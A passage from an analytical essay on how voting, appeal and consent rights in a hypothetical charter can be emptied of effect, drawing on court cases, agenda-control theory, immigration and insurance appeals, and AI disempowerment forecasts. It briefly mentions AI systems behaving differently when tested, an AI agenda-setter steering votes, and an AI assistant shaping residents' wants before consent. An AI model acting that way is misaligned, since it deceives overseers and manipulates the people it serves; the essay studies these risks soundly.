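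Lenders' behavior was crucial to the ruling. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the Court relied on the German court's description, in which a poor score led to a refusal in almost every case. The Court also worried that there would be a gap in protection if only the refusal counted as the decision. SCHUFA would not have a decision-maker's duty to explain its score, and the lender usually couldn't explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. After the ruling, according to Michalsons, the case went back to the court in Wiesbaden to determine whether a German exemption allowed this kind of scoring.

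The judges in *Presley* looked at which offices voters filled, and those in the Lisbon case looked at which powers parliament kept. In *SCHUFA* the judges asked whose output settled the matter in practice, even though another party had the legal power to decide. This third approach is the most promising for AI advice, although whether a decision-maker draws "strongly" on the advice is a matter of degree, and someone has to gather the facts.

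### If an AI system drafted, advised and carried out

Suppose an AI system drafts every energy bill in the charter's polity, advises assembly members how to vote, and runs the grid under the act they pass. The assembly still debates each bill and could legally reject it.

Under the reasoning in *Presley*, the voters would have no complaint, because they still elect the same assembly. They could invoke the exception for a change that in effect replaces an elected office. But the assembly would still choose and pay for the AI system, and that kind of control was enough for Russell County's arrangement to stand.

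A court that followed the Lisbon judgment could object to the act as a blanket empowerment if it told the AI system to run the grid "in the public interest" and set no other limits. The court would find it harder to review the system's drafting and advice, because the assembly would keep all its legal powers. One could argue that members who can't evaluate a bill have lost their freedom to act as surely as if a treaty had taken it away. But unlike the German complainants, the charter's voters would have no treaty or statute to point to, only the assembly's habit of relying on the system.

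Article 22 would directly cover an AI system that cut off a household's electricity without human involvement. It would not cover the assembly's energy bill, because the article concerns decisions about individuals. The idea behind SCHUFA can still be extended to a legislature. If the AI system advised against 50 bills and the assembly rejected 49 of them, its advice would look like the real decision. The comparison is less clear when the AI system drafts bills, because a lender either refuses a loan or doesn't, whereas members might amend a bill in forty places and leave its basic choices as the system wrote them.

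The extended test would also catch harmless cases. An assembly that always follows its flood engineers draws strongly on their advice, and few voters would want it to stop. Such false alarms matter less in data protection, where finding that a decision has been made gives the consumer safeguards without implying that the lender did anything wrong. They would matter more if a court could strike down a law because the assembly had followed expert advice.

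None of the three tests deals well with computing power. Its owners began to allocate it without any change to election rules or any transfer of power from the assembly. The SCHUFA approach would confirm that the owners decide, which is already clear, but it has no standard for whether they should. The Lisbon judgment comes closer: its 2009 list of sensitive areas doesn't include computing, but its broader principle that voters must be able to shape their living conditions might apply if computing power came to determine who got medical treatment or who could run a business.

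The Lisbon and SCHUFA tests work better together, because the first can identify decisions that belong with the elected body and the second can show whether that body is making them. Kennedy's objection would remain, since almost anything a government does affects the power of elected officials. Stevens's figures answer it only in part. They show that officials can review thousands of separate changes, but when power moves through advice or discretion, there may be no particular change to review.

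### Forecasts that authority will stay while power moves

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, predicts that elections will continue but representatives will ratify recommendations from automated systems that they can't understand. In this account, AI systems that select information for the attention it attracts push governments from one visible crisis to the next. Human deliberation then seems slow and expensive, so institutions delegate more decisions to AI. Their staff lose the ability to judge the results, which leads to further delegation. Formal channels for objecting could make matters worse by lending legitimacy to decisions that objections almost never change.

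Sahoo supports the prediction with a simulation. It tracks the human capacity to contest AI recommendations, which changes each year as follows:

capacity next year = capacity this year × (1 − 0.08D − 0.09U)

D is the share of decisions that people delegate, and U is 1 if they leave their remaining capacity unused and 0 otherwise. With full delegation and no use, capacity falls by 17 percent a year, leaving about 16 percent after ten years and 6 percent after fifteen. Sahoo puts the point of no return at 15 to 20 years with these settings, 40 to 50 with slower rates and 8 to 12 with faster ones. Because it always arrives, Sahoo considers the conclusion robust.

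However, capacity can never grow in the equation, even if a ministry hires engineers or trains its staff to check the AI system's work. As long as people keep delegating, capacity must decline, and the rates affect only how long that takes. The simulation shows what Sahoo's assumptions imply and is not independent evidence for them.

The paper's historical data don't fill the gap. Sahoo reports that US federal spending on prevention (such as preparedness and long-term planning) fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, and did not recover after the financial crisis. AI did not cause that decline, and lower spending isn't the same as losing the ability to govern. Sahoo also gives these sums as roughly 86 and 52 percent of all federal spending, which can't be right, because the federal government spends trillions of dollars a year.

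Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (2026), describe how decisions can also move to the companies that develop AI models, which none of the court cases involved. A government that buys a model also gets the developer's rules about what the model may say, which requests it refuses and which arguments it treats as reasonable. If officials lack the skill or the mandate to change these defaults, the developer ends up making choices that would otherwise fall to elected politicians. This can happen even when the model works exactly as its developer intended. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues accept that governments can often customize models, and that models anyone can download and adapt make governments less dependent on developers, so they expect the problem mainly where states lack the capacity to adapt models.

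They also explain why it would be hard to prove that decisions had moved in this way. An AI system's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its output, it can make more decisions than any auditor could examine, and trade secrets may prevent investigators from inspecting it. They propose that public bodies record every AI-assisted decision by default, and that safeguards tighten as AI takes on more important tasks. For example, a court that moved from AI research memos to AI bail recommendations would have to tell the people affected, provide a way to appeal and have a human sign off. Using AI to draft legally operative text would require an outside audit or advance permission. The SCHUFA case suggests a weakness in the human sign-off, since an official who approves nearly every recommendation adds little beyond a signature.

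Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues say that all the risks they describe are already visible to varying degrees. Their paper is better grounded than Sahoo's simulation because it draws on existing research about AI and political institutions, but it is still mainly an argument because they collected no new data. Better evidence would show how often officials depart from an AI recommendation, whether they could have defended a different choice, and whether that choice then took effect, similar to what the German court reported about lenders.

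## When elections are held over minor questions

The charter's assembly could keep all its legal powers and still never decide anything important. It might spend four years on school holidays and the opening hours of parks, because nobody puts energy, policing or the division of wealth to a vote. Or it might vote on energy, but only between two plans drawn up by the owner of the power stations. Officials would count the votes honestly and carry out the result, but people would still have little say in how they live.

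*Agenda control* is the power to decide which questions and options come to a vote, and in what order. Someone has to have it, since an assembly can't vote on everything at once, and in a healthy democracy it mostly belongs to politicians whom voters can remove. Article 1 becomes hollow when people whom voters can't replace or overrule use agenda control to keep the major choices off the ballot. Unlike relocation, which gives a decision to someone else, agenda control can prevent the decision altogether. For example, an old energy policy might continue for decades because no one gets to propose another.

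### Power over what never comes up

Around 1960, American social scientists disagreed about who held power in the country's towns. Robert Dahl studied New Haven, Connecticut, by examining actual decisions and recording who got a policy adopted against opposition or vetoed someone else's. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that this method missed a second "face" of power, which people exercise when they uphold values and rules of procedure that keep certain issues out of public debate. In *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), they called this "nondecision-making" and described it as limiting decisions to "safe" issues.

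*Two Faces of Power* discusses a citizens' commission that worked with New Haven's mayor, Richard Lee. The commission never vetoed his proposals or made any of its own, which Dahl took as evidence that it had almost no power. But Dahl also reported that Lee was good at judging what the commission would accept. As the paper points out, it might have been so powerful that he never proposed anything it would oppose. Likewise, an energy company that has never fought a bill in the charter's assembly might have no influence there, or so much that members don't introduce bills it would dislike.

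Dahl accepted that an elite might shape opinion so thoroughly that people only seemed to agree with it, but he insisted that researchers could confirm this only by studying concrete decisions. His caution was reasonable, because anyone who treats silence as proof of power could conclude that any town has a hidden ruler. Still, an investigator can look for bills that members drafted and then dropped, and for rules about who may introduce which bills. Some struggles over what comes to a vote are also open, such as fights in the US Congress over whether to end debate on a bill.

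Bachrach and Baratz added that people who dominate a town may not know it, because nobody has ever seriously challenged them. An AI system that planned the assembly's timetable could keep energy off the timetable for years without anyone intending it, for instance by giving the most time to subjects that members had often raised.

### Reserved powers and licensed candidates

Authoritarian governments have long held elections without risking their power. *The Menu of Manipulation* (Andreas Schedler, 2002) lists seven conditions for a democratic election and compares them to the links of a chain, which fails if any link breaks.

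One condition is that elections give the winners real power to decide. Rulers can violate it by not letting voters choose who holds the highest offices, as in Brazil from 1964 to 1985, or by keeping whole areas of policy from elected officials, as the military did in Chile after Pinochet. Another is that citizens are free to form parties and put forward their own candidates and policies. When Schedler wrote, state agencies and religious authorities in Iran were checking candidates' revolutionary credentials before voters could choose among them.

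Schedler compared a gross violation of any one condition to multiplication by zero. On this view, an election that meets six conditions perfectly but grossly violates the seventh is not even partly democratic. But he accepted that elected offices have limited powers everywhere, and he left it to judgment how much power a government may withhold from them before the violation becomes gross.

People could disagree about whether elections in British India were held over minor questions. The Government of India Act 1919 divided the work of each provincial government in two. Ministers answerable to a largely elected council ran the "transferred" subjects, which included education and public health. The British governor and his executive councillors, who did not answer to the council, kept the "reserved" subjects, which included police and finance. If the council refused money for a reserved subject,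 the governor could spend it anyway by certifying that it was essential.

Education and health mattered, and the choice of minister would have made a difference to a province's children. But a minister who wanted new schools had to get the money from a finance department he didn't control, so the reserved powers also limited what voters could achieve with the transferred ones. In 1924, councillors in Bengal and the Central Provinces protested by refusing to fund the ministers' salaries or cutting them to almost nothing. The governors responded by taking over the transferred subjects. The councillors could disrupt the part of government they controlled, but this gave them no control over the police.

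The Act did not empty an existing right of effect, because its voters, a small fraction of the adult population, had never controlled the police. It also stated what it withheld, and its preamble promised gradual progress towards responsible government, so a defender could present the division as a first stage. Article 1 of the charter has no list of reserved subjects, so if the assembly never got to vote on policing or finance, its voters would have to discover this for themselves.

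### Facebook's user votes

In February 2009, Facebook changed its terms so it could keep using people's information after they left the site. After protests, it withdrew the change and offered users a vote on its rules. *A Democracy called Facebook?*, by Engelmann, Grossklags and Papakyriakopoulos, describes the procedure. A proposed change went to a vote if it attracted more than 7,000 comments, and the result was binding only if more than 30 percent of active users voted. Facebook held three votes before it abolished the system.

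| Vote | Active users | Votes cast | Votes needed to bind | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | 200 million | over 600,000 | 60 million | 74.3% for the new rules | New rules adopted |
| June 2012 | over 900 million | 342,632 | 270 million | 86.9% against the changes | Changes adopted |
| December 2012 | 1.06 billion | 668,872 | 318 million | 88% against the changes | Changes adopted, voting abolished |

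Only the majority that agreed with Facebook got its way. The two votes in 2012 had a more basic flaw than their agenda, because nobody had to obey the results. Facebook could reply that it followed its published rules, and that a tiny minority should not bind a billion people. Writing for the company in *Our Site Governance Vote*, Elliot Schrage (2012) said that it had tried hard to get people to vote, and that their comments had led it to clarify its proposals. But Engelmann and colleagues found complaints from some users that the notice had gone to a spam folder or arrived after voting had closed.

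Even a binding vote would have covered only part of what mattered to users. They could vote on the site's usage policies but not on its features, such as a home page redesign that many of them disliked (*Facebook Adopting New Usage Policies*). Before the first vote, Bonneau, Preibusch and colleagues (2009) had called the scheme "democracy theatre" in *Comments on Facebook's Proposed Governance Scheme*, warning that the company would choose the options put to a vote and could keep proposing changes until people tired of voting.

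The final vote shows how much the choice of options can matter. Facebook combined three changes in one package: new message filters, the use of people's Instagram data in their profiles, and the end of voting. Someone who wanted the filters but also wanted to keep the vote could not choose both.

Bonneau and colleagues thought that only the threat of bad publicity driving users away really influenced Facebook. What happened fits their view fairly well. The protests of February 2009 led the company to reverse a policy before users had any vote, and neither of the majorities against the company in 2012 led it to reverse one. Being able to leave gave users more influence over Facebook than their votes did.

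### How the order of votes can decide the result

Agenda control can be decisive even when every option is on the ballot and the result is binding. Suppose three members of the charter's assembly must decide how to use a surplus from the sale of energy. Option A is to build hospitals, B is to lower energy prices, and C is to pay everyone cash. The members rank the options as follows:

- Ada: A > B > C
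- Ben: B > C > A
- Cleo: C > A > B

The members vote on two options at a time, and the majority wins. A beats B with the votes of Ada and Cleo, B beats C with those of Ada and Ben, and C beats A with those of Ben and Cleo. The majority's preferences form a cycle in which every option loses to one of the others, even though each member's own ranking is consistent.

The chair chooses which two options to put to the vote first. The winner then faces the third.

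| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| B against C | B | B against A | A |
| A against C | C | C against B | B |
| A against B | A | A against C | C |

The chair can get any result by putting the desired option to the vote last. The members vote honestly each time, without bribes or threats, and two of the three prefer the final result to the option it beat in the last vote.

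The members might try to defend themselves by voting strategically. If the chair starts with A against B, Ada can see that A would then lose to C, her last choice. She can vote for B instead, and B will then beat C. But a chair who expects this can still get C by starting with B against C, with the winner to face A. Everyone can see that B would lose to A and that C would beat A, so the first vote is a choice between A and C as the final result. Ben and Cleo both prefer C, so C wins. The chair can still obtain any of the three results, but has to know whether the members are thinking ahead.

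This control over the result depends on the circle. If Cleo's ranking were C > B > A, B would beat both other options and so win in any order. A chair who wanted C could then get it only by leaving B off the ballot, since C would beat A by two votes to one.

The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 how far such circles can extend. His theorem is about options that differ in at least two respects, such as how much to spend on police and how much on schools. Each voter has an ideal combination and prefers options closer to it. Unless some option can win or tie a majority vote against every other, which is rare, a series of majority votes can lead from any option to any other. Every voter may even like the final option less than the first.

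It may seem impossible for majorities to vote themselves into something they all dislike, but a simpler case shows how it happens. Suppose three districts share 90 units of energy equally and each wants as much as possible for itself. The company that supplies the energy sets the agenda and keeps whatever the districts don't get. It proposes three changes in turn:

1. The districts get 35, 35 and 0. The first two gain, so they vote for it, and the company keeps 20.
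2. The districts get 40, 0 and 5. The first and third gain, and the company keeps 45.
3. The districts get 0, 5 and 10. The second and third gain, and the company keeps 75.

Every district started with 30 units, and now none has more than 10.

McKelvey's theorem describes what someone with complete control of the agenda could do to voters who don't look beyond the current proposal. It doesn't show that real assemblies drift like this. Districts that foresaw the third vote would have reason to reject the first, and if any district could propose a return to equal shares, all three would vote for it. Voters are therefore much safer if they know where the votes are leading and can make proposals of their own. An AI system that drew up the assembly's agenda might predict members' votes well enough to find sequences that a human chair would miss. If members also relied on it to tell them where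 a series of votes was leading, they would lose much of their ability to resist.

### An election over handouts

In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, described how elections might lose their importance. She doesn't expect a country like the United States to abolish the vote. In her scenario, small groups within the parties still nominate the candidates, but they increasingly automate the work with biased AI systems run by big technology companies. Only candidates who approve of what the companies are doing get through.

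In one scenario, nobody has a job any more, so election candidates compete over state handouts, and whoever offers the most generous ones wins. People accept this because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a small group of oligarchs decides the country's foreign policy and investments, and shapes what people believe, including about whether AI systems deserve rights.

The scenario combines the reserved powers and the screened candidates that Schedler found in authoritarian elections. It also violates another of his conditions, that voters can form their preferences freely. Hadshar offered it as an illustration and did not estimate how likely it was. She also thought that AI tools might help large numbers of people coordinate, which could make the majority more powerful than it has ever been. The scenario requires that companies can screen every serious party's candidates, because even one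 unscreened party could campaign on foreign policy and investment.

Someone could also object that handouts are not a minor question. If nobody has a job, the size of the state's payment determines what people eat and where they live, and a voter might reasonably care more about that than about any treaty.

### Who decides what is minor

One way to settle such a dispute is to compare the stakes. Bachrach and Baratz distinguished the weight of power, meaning how strongly it affects what people value, from its domain, meaning how many people it affects. Suppose the candidates' offers differ by 500 a year for each of the charter's million adults, or 500 million in total. If the choice between two investment plans makes a difference of 10 billion a year, it is twenty times as important in money terms. But 500 has far more weight for someone who would otherwise go hungry, and neither choice can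 be compared in money with a military alliance. Estimating the stakes takes a forecast and a ranking of values, and people disagree about both. Whoever officially made these estimates would also gain a lot of control over the agenda.

It is often easier to agree on whether later voters could reverse a decision. The next assembly can raise a payment that turns out to be too low, but it can't undo a war. Hadshar worried that AI systems might one day enforce deals between great powers forever, and no later election could change those either. Facebook's decision to end voting was major in this sense, because users could not vote to bring it back. But in much of ordinary politics, reversibility is a poor guide to what matters. Felling an old oak is irreversible but matters little to most people, and tax rates matter to nearly everyone even though they are easy to change. Officials could also make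 a series of small, reversible decisions that together commit the polity to one source of energy for a century.

The voters could instead decide what is major. The charter might let any 50,000 adults, or 5 percent, force a binding vote on a question in their own words. This wouldn't require an official definition of what is major, and it would fit Schedler's view that citizens themselves must determine the alternatives. It is essential that they write the question themselves. Facebook's users could force a vote with 7,000 comments, but the company would then draw up the alternatives, according to Out-Law News' *Facebook users may get to vote on company's data use policy*.

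However, voters can't demand a vote on something they have never heard of. The charter's adults might never ask who should allocate computing power if they didn't know that anyone was allocating it. Hadshar's oligarchs could also influence which questions people thought worth asking. And a rule that requires 50,000 signatures would do little for a village of 800 people whose problem nobody else cared about.

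Voters' own judgment of what matters is still the best starting point, because anyone who overrules it takes over their agenda. Voters also need a public record of the major decisions that others are making, so that they know what they could put on the ballot. An irreversible decision should go to a vote even if nobody has asked for one, because future voters can't sign a petition today. Estimates of the stakes would be most useful as arguments in a campaign, where voters could reject them.

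On this approach, the handouts in Hadshar's scenario would be a major question if voters treated them as one. Article 1 would still be largely hollow in that scenario, because people who also wanted to vote on foreign policy would have no candidate willing to raise it.

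## When courts hear appeals but change nothing

Voters who have lost control over general policy may still want protection against particular mistakes. Article 2 of the charter lets anyone appeal a public decision to a court. Suppose an agency stops a woman's disability payment because it has confused her with someone of the same name. She appeals, and a judge hears her case and issues a written ruling. The polity has fully complied with Article 2, even if her payment never resumes.

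An *effective remedy* is an appeal that can find an error and have it corrected in time to matter. It needs five things:

1. People can reach the court. They know about the decision, can afford to appeal and can present their case.
2. The judge is able to find the error, which takes evidence, skill, time and independence from the agency.
3. The judge has the power to correct it.
4. The correction comes before the harm is beyond repair.
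5. The agency obeys the ruling.

Hearings can go on as before when any one of these conditions is missing. If the filing fee is three months' income, the court is open but the woman can't afford to use it. If the judge reads only the agency's summary, in which the two women appear as one person, the judge will see nothing wrong. If the judge can only ask the agency to reconsider, the agency may reach the same decision again. Even a correct ruling won't help her much if she has already lost her home. And the agency can send a lawyer to every hearing but ignore the rulings against it.

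Weaknesses at each stage of the appeals process multiply. If half the people an agency has wronged appeal, judges spot half the errors in those appeals, and the agency obeys half the rulings, it corrects only one error in eight.

An effective remedy doesn't guarantee that the person appealing will win, since the agency may have been right. If a court never reverses an agency's decisions, its review may be useless, or the decisions may all have been correct.

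### Airey v. Ireland

Johanna Airey, from Cork, wanted a judicial separation from her husband, who had been convicted of assaulting her. Only the High Court could grant one. Irish law allowed her to appear there without a lawyer, so the government argued that she had access to the court. A contested case with a lawyer cost £800 to £1,200, or 20 to 30 weeks of her take-home pay, and Ireland had no legal aid for civil cases.

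In *Airey v. Ireland* (1979), the European Court of Human Rights found by five votes to two that Ireland had breached Johanna Airey's right of access to a court. It held that the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees "not rights that are theoretical or illusory but rights that are practical and effective". Without a lawyer, Airey would have had to prove cruelty, find and question witnesses and argue complicated points of law in a dispute about her own marriage. The Court also noted that the petitioner had a lawyer in all 255 separation cases brought in Ireland from 1972 to 1978. The figure does not prove that petitioners needed lawyers, because those who could afford them may simply have preferred to have them, but it fits the judges' view that hardly anyone could manage alone.

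The government replied that it had put no obstacle in Airey's way and wasn't responsible for her personal circumstances. Judge O'Donoghue, dissenting, also saw no evidence that she had ever tried to approach the High Court. The majority answered that a practical obstacle can breach the Convention just as a legal one can. They left Ireland free to choose legal aid, a simpler procedure or another solution, and accepted that some people in other cases could do without a lawyer. Ireland introduced civil legal aid in 1980, according to the Council of Europe's *Airey v. Ireland*, so the ruling changed something for people other than Airey.

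Article 13 of the Convention gives everyone whose Convention rights are violated "an effective remedy before a national authority", even if officials committed the violation. Airey also relied on Article 13, but the Court didn't rule on it because it had already found a breach of the right of access to a court, which it considered stricter. Article 2 of the charter is broader than Article 13 because it covers any public decision, but it doesn't contain the word "effective". The woman who lost her disability payment would therefore need judges willing to read Article 2 as the European Court read the Convention.

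### Immigration appeals in the United States

Airey never got into the courtroom. A failed remedy is harder to notice when people do get in, or can at least file papers. The Board of Immigration Appeals, part of the US Justice Department, reviews the rulings of immigration judges, including deportation orders. The Attorney General appoints its members and can change its procedures.

The Board of Immigration Appeals received fewer than 3,000 new appeals and motions in 1984 and more than 28,000 in 1998. In 1999, the Justice Department responded by letting a single member, instead of a panel of three, affirm certain decisions without giving reasons. In 2002, it required this in every case that met the criteria and cut the Board from 23 authorized seats to 11. In *Appellate Procedures for the Board of Immigration Appeals* (2026), the Executive Office for Immigration Review, which runs the immigration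 courts and the Board, called the first round of streamlining a success, citing a 50 percent rise in productivity in 2001.

A 2003 study by the law firm Dorsey & Whitney for the American Bar Association found that the Board had ruled for the people appealing in about one case in four before the 2002 changes and about one in ten afterwards. The Board may have been missing more errors, or it may have been too generous before, or it may have been clearing weak cases first. In *Benslimane v. Gonzales* (2005), Judge Richard Posner reported that his federal appeals court had reversed the Board, at least in part, in 40 percent of the 136 cases the court had decided on the merits over the past year. This shows that the Board was letting many errors through, although 40 percent was not its overall error rate, because the cases people take to federal court are not a random selection.

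The process was also slower than it seemed. The Executive Office for Immigration Review cites a 2012 report by the department's inspector general, which found that the agency's method of counting gave an average of 54 days for an appeal to a single member, while the whole process took 372. A ruling cannot undo the harm of waiting a year in detention.

By 2025, pending appeals had risen to 202,946, from 37,285 ten years earlier. The department cut the Board again, from 28 authorized seats to 15, and in February 2026 issued an interim rule that made dismissal the default. A single member would dismiss an appeal "without further consideration" unless that member referred it to the full Board and a majority voted, within ten days of filing, to hear it. The rule also cut the deadline for most appeals from 30 days to 10 and treated any argument missing from the first notice as abandoned.

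To justify this, the department pointed out that the Board had sustained only 123 of 55,065 appeals on the merits in about two years, or 0.2 percent, and concluded that the Board generally agrees with immigration judges. That number leaves out remands, in which the Board sends a case back to the judge. Remands can follow a routine update of background checks, but many appeals also succeed through them. Brooklyn Defender Services, a legal-aid group, told a court that the Board had decided 45 of its appeals since 2021, sustaining 23 and dismissing 22. All but one of the 23 were remands, so the group won about half of its decided cases but would have only one win if remands were left out. Its success rate is probably well above average, since its clients had lawyers and only 33 percent of people in removal proceedings did in 2024.

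The department's better argument is that people who lose before an immigration judge could reach a federal court within weeks instead of waiting years for the Board to agree with the judge. But as Sury (2026) explains in *New BIA Procedural Rules*, federal courts can't review many of the discretionary and factual findings in these cases, and the authorities can deport someone as soon as the Board dismisses the appeal unless a court steps in. The department also wanted the Board to concentrate on novel or complex legal questions, but a case can depend on a simple factual error, such as a judge misreading a date or confusing two people with the same name.

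After five legal-aid groups sued, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia struck down the default dismissals, the 10-day deadline and the rule on abandoned arguments on March 8, the day before they were due to take effect (*Amica Center for Immigrant Rights v. Executive Office for Immigration Review*, 2026). The court ruled that the department should have asked for public comments first, and didn't decide whether the new procedure was fair. The department collected 1,615 comments and on November 17 published a final rule that brought back all three provisions for decisions issued from December 17, 2026 (*US Cuts Immigrant Appeal Window to 10 Days*, The Rio Times, 2026). *U.S. Revokes Key Protection for Immigration Appeals, Shortens Deadline to 10 Days* (Navarro, 2026) reports that the Board then stopped accepting late appeals even in extraordinary circumstances.

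The lawsuit itself met all five conditions. The groups reached a judge, who found an error and corrected it in time, and the department obeyed. But the error was a missing consultation, so correcting it delayed the new procedure by nine months and otherwise changed little.

The department promised that the Board would consider the entire record before dismissing an appeal. In the year to September 2026, the Board received 169,538 appeals, an average of about 45 per working day for each of 15 members. People still have the right to appeal, but it is hard to see how anyone could search that many records for mistakes.

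### Insurance denials that nobody appeals

American health insurers reverse many of their refusals when patients appeal, but few patients do. In Medicare Advantage, private insurers provide publicly funded coverage, mainly to older people, and often require approval before treatment. KFF, a health policy research group, found that in 2023 these insurers fully or partly denied 3.2 million requests for approval. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7 percent of the denials, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7 percent of those they reconsidered. In plans sold through the federal insurance marketplace, people appealed fewer than 1 percent of denied claims that year, and insurers reversed 44 percent of the denials they reconsidered.

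Appeals overturned about 306,000 Medicare Advantage denials, just under 10 percent of the total. If patients appealed every bad denial, the rest were sound. If the denials that nobody appealed were wrong as often as the appealed ones, insurers wrongly refused another 2.3 million requests. The true number is probably between these two estimates, because doctors have more reason to fight a clear mistake. Some reversals also follow from paperwork the insurer hadn't seen before, so they don't prove that the original decision was careless.

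The same gap complicates disputes over algorithms. In *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, a lawsuit filed in 2023, patients' families allege that the insurer used an algorithm, nH Predict, to cut short nursing care after hospital stays. They claim that over 90 percent of the denials patients appealed were reversed, and that only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed several claims but let those for breach of contract go ahead. Even if the 90 percent figure is accurate, it covers a tiny and unusual group of cases, so it can't be used as the algorithm's overall error rate. The lack of appeals from the other 99.8 percent is also not evidence that the insurer's decisions were right.

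### Testing a court with known errors

Suppose the charter's court decides 1,000 appeals a year and 20 succeed. A minister might be pleased that only 2 percent of the decisions were wrong. But if the court never reverses a correct decision,

share of appeals that succeed = share of appealed decisions that are wrong × share of errors the court finds

A court that reverses 20 of 1,000 appealed decisions, or 2 percent, may have corrected every wrong decision, or there may have been 200 wrong decisions, of which it missed 180. More appeals of the same kind would not show which is true, because the court would keep reversing 2 percent in either case.

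One way to tell them apart is to submit 100 cases with errors the testers already know about, much as airport security agencies insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of ordinary bags. A court that finds every error would reverse all 100, and a court that finds one in ten would reverse about 10. If the charter's court reversed 25, the testers would estimate that 2 ÷ 0.25 = 8 percent of the appealed decisions were wrong.

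With only 100 test cases, the result depends partly on chance. A court that reverses 10 of them might be finding anywhere from about 5 to 18 percent of errors. The share of wrong decisions would then be between about 11 and 40 percent, still far above the minister's 2 percent.

The testers should also include decisions they know to be correct, because a court that reversed everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Even a few mistaken reversals change the estimated error rate a great deal. If the court finds 10 percent of errors but also overturns 1 percent of correct decisions, 20 successful appeals in 1,000 would mean that about 11 percent of the decisions were wrong. The 111 wrong decisions would produce about 11 of the successful appeals, and the 889 correct ones would produce about 9.

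Choosing the errors is difficult because a court that catches easily planted ones, such as a wrong birth date or a sum that doesn't add up, might still miss an official's prejudice or a biased medical report. Testers can only plant errors they can recognize, but they could make the test more realistic by using old cases in which someone discovered the mistake years later. They should also write some appeals as a frightened person without a lawyer would, since a court may find errors only when a professional points to them. The test starts with an appeal already filed, so it can't detect the problem that Airey had, or that most patients have with their insurers.

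A court that recognizes the test cases can ruin the test. Suppose it normally finds one error in ten, but recognizes 90 of the 100 test cases and examines those with great care. It will reverse 91 cases, made up of those 90 and one of the other ten. The estimate of wrong decisions then falls from 20 percent to 2.2 percent, although nothing has improved for people with real cases. Human judges might recognize a test from an unfamiliar address or a file with no earlier correspondence. An AI judge might notice subtler clues, and AI systems sometimes behave differently when tested.

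A safer method is to recheck a random sample of real appeals after the court has rejected them. If the court found every error, none of the 980 rejected appeals should have succeeded. If it found only one in ten, 180 should have, and a sample of 100 would contain about 18 of them. The court can't give the sampled cases special treatment, because they are chosen after it rules. It could be more careful with every appeal, but that would be welcome. The method does require someone who can recheck the cases better than the court did. The known-error test avoids this problem because the testers know the answers in advance, so both methods are worth using.

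### When AI decides and AI reviews

One AI system might have stopped the woman's disability payment, and another might hear her appeal. If the first system makes 1,000 errors, everyone affected appeals, and the second system finds 90 percent of the errors, 100 remain. If the second system tends to make the same mistakes as the first, it might find only 10 percent and leave 900. Two systems could share most of their weaknesses even if they have different names and are run by different public bodies.

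Kolt (2026) argues in *Superintelligence and Law* that because companies build specialized AI systems on a small number of general models, a system that drafts laws and one that writes court opinions might use the same model and inherit the same reasoning and values. Kolt bases this on how companies build AI today and does not measure how often such systems make the same errors. Human officials and judges also share blind spots, especially if they went to the same schools. But judges differ from one another, so a person with a good case can hope to find a better judge on a further appeal. If every court ran copies of one model, a further appeal might add very little.

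A test for this should therefore use errors that the deciding system has made, because errors invented by people might be ones that both systems can detect.

AI could also make remedies more effective. It could write a good appeal for anyone, free and in any language, and a court could rule the same day. Because 88 percent of the Medicare Advantage patients' denials went unchallenged, this might help them more than better judges would. If a system has made the same mistake 10,000 times, one successful appeal could correct every instance, as long as the agency fixes the system and reopens the old cases. But speed can also harm people. Kolt warns that automated enforcement might penalize people before a court has heard their challenge to a law.

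Keeping a human judge may not solve the problem of shared errors if she relies on AI too. Kolt reports that some US federal judges already use AI to research case law and draft opinions. Whether such a judge is an independent check depends on what she would notice without the AI system's help. She may notice two different birth dates if she opens the woman's file, but an AI analysis that lists the claimant's identity as "confirmed" gives her no reason to open it. If she reads only the analysis, it is arguably the real decision, as with the credit score in the SCHUFA case.

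Human reviewers may also spend too little time on a case to notice errors. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had used a computer system to reject over 300,000 payment claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that the system was meant to speed up payment for routine procedures, but 1.2 seconds is too little time to review a medical file.

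The known-error test can show how much a judge contributes beyond the AI analysis. She receives 100 appeals against wrong decisions, half with an AI analysis that identifies the error and half with one that defends the decision. If she reverses 48 of the first 50 and 4 of the second 50, the AI analysis in effect determines the outcome. If she reverses 48 and 40, she is finding most of the errors herself. She would probably do better if she read the file and wrote down a provisional view before seeing the analysis. That takes up time the AI system was supposed to save, so a busy court might require it only for a random sample of appeals.

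## When consent is requested but shaped in advance

A court can correct a decision only after someone has made it. Article 3 of the charter should protect people earlier, because it requires public authorities to get their consent before making major changes to their lives. Suppose the energy authority wants to flood a valley for a reservoir and move its 2,000 adult residents to a new town. The authority's AI system discusses the plan with each resident and asks for a signature. If they all sign, the authority has followed Article 3 to the letter, but the signatures alone don't show that the residents had any control over what happened to them.

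Consent gives people control if they have the relevant information, a real alternative and the ability to refuse without penalty. They must also reach a judgment that the party seeking their consent has not produced for them.

The authority can collect signatures even if one of these conditions fails. The form might describe the warm new flats but leave out that the nearest hospital is ninety minutes away. It might offer a choice between two new towns but no option to stay. Or residents might be free to stay but lose their energy rebate if they do. An inspector could discover all of this from the form and the payment records. The inspector would find it much harder to discover that the authority also runs the AI assistant residents talk to every evening, and that the assistant has spent two years describing the valley as dull and unsafe. By the time the form arrives, the residents want to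 leave, and they would truthfully say they signed willingly.

### The fox and the grapes

In the fable, a fox can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* uses the story to ask why a society should judge its arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. The fox loses nothing by his own standards if someone keeps him from the grapes, but he thinks they are sour only because he can't have them. If people's wants adapted without limit, every policy would satisfy them, so their wants could not help anyone choose between policies.

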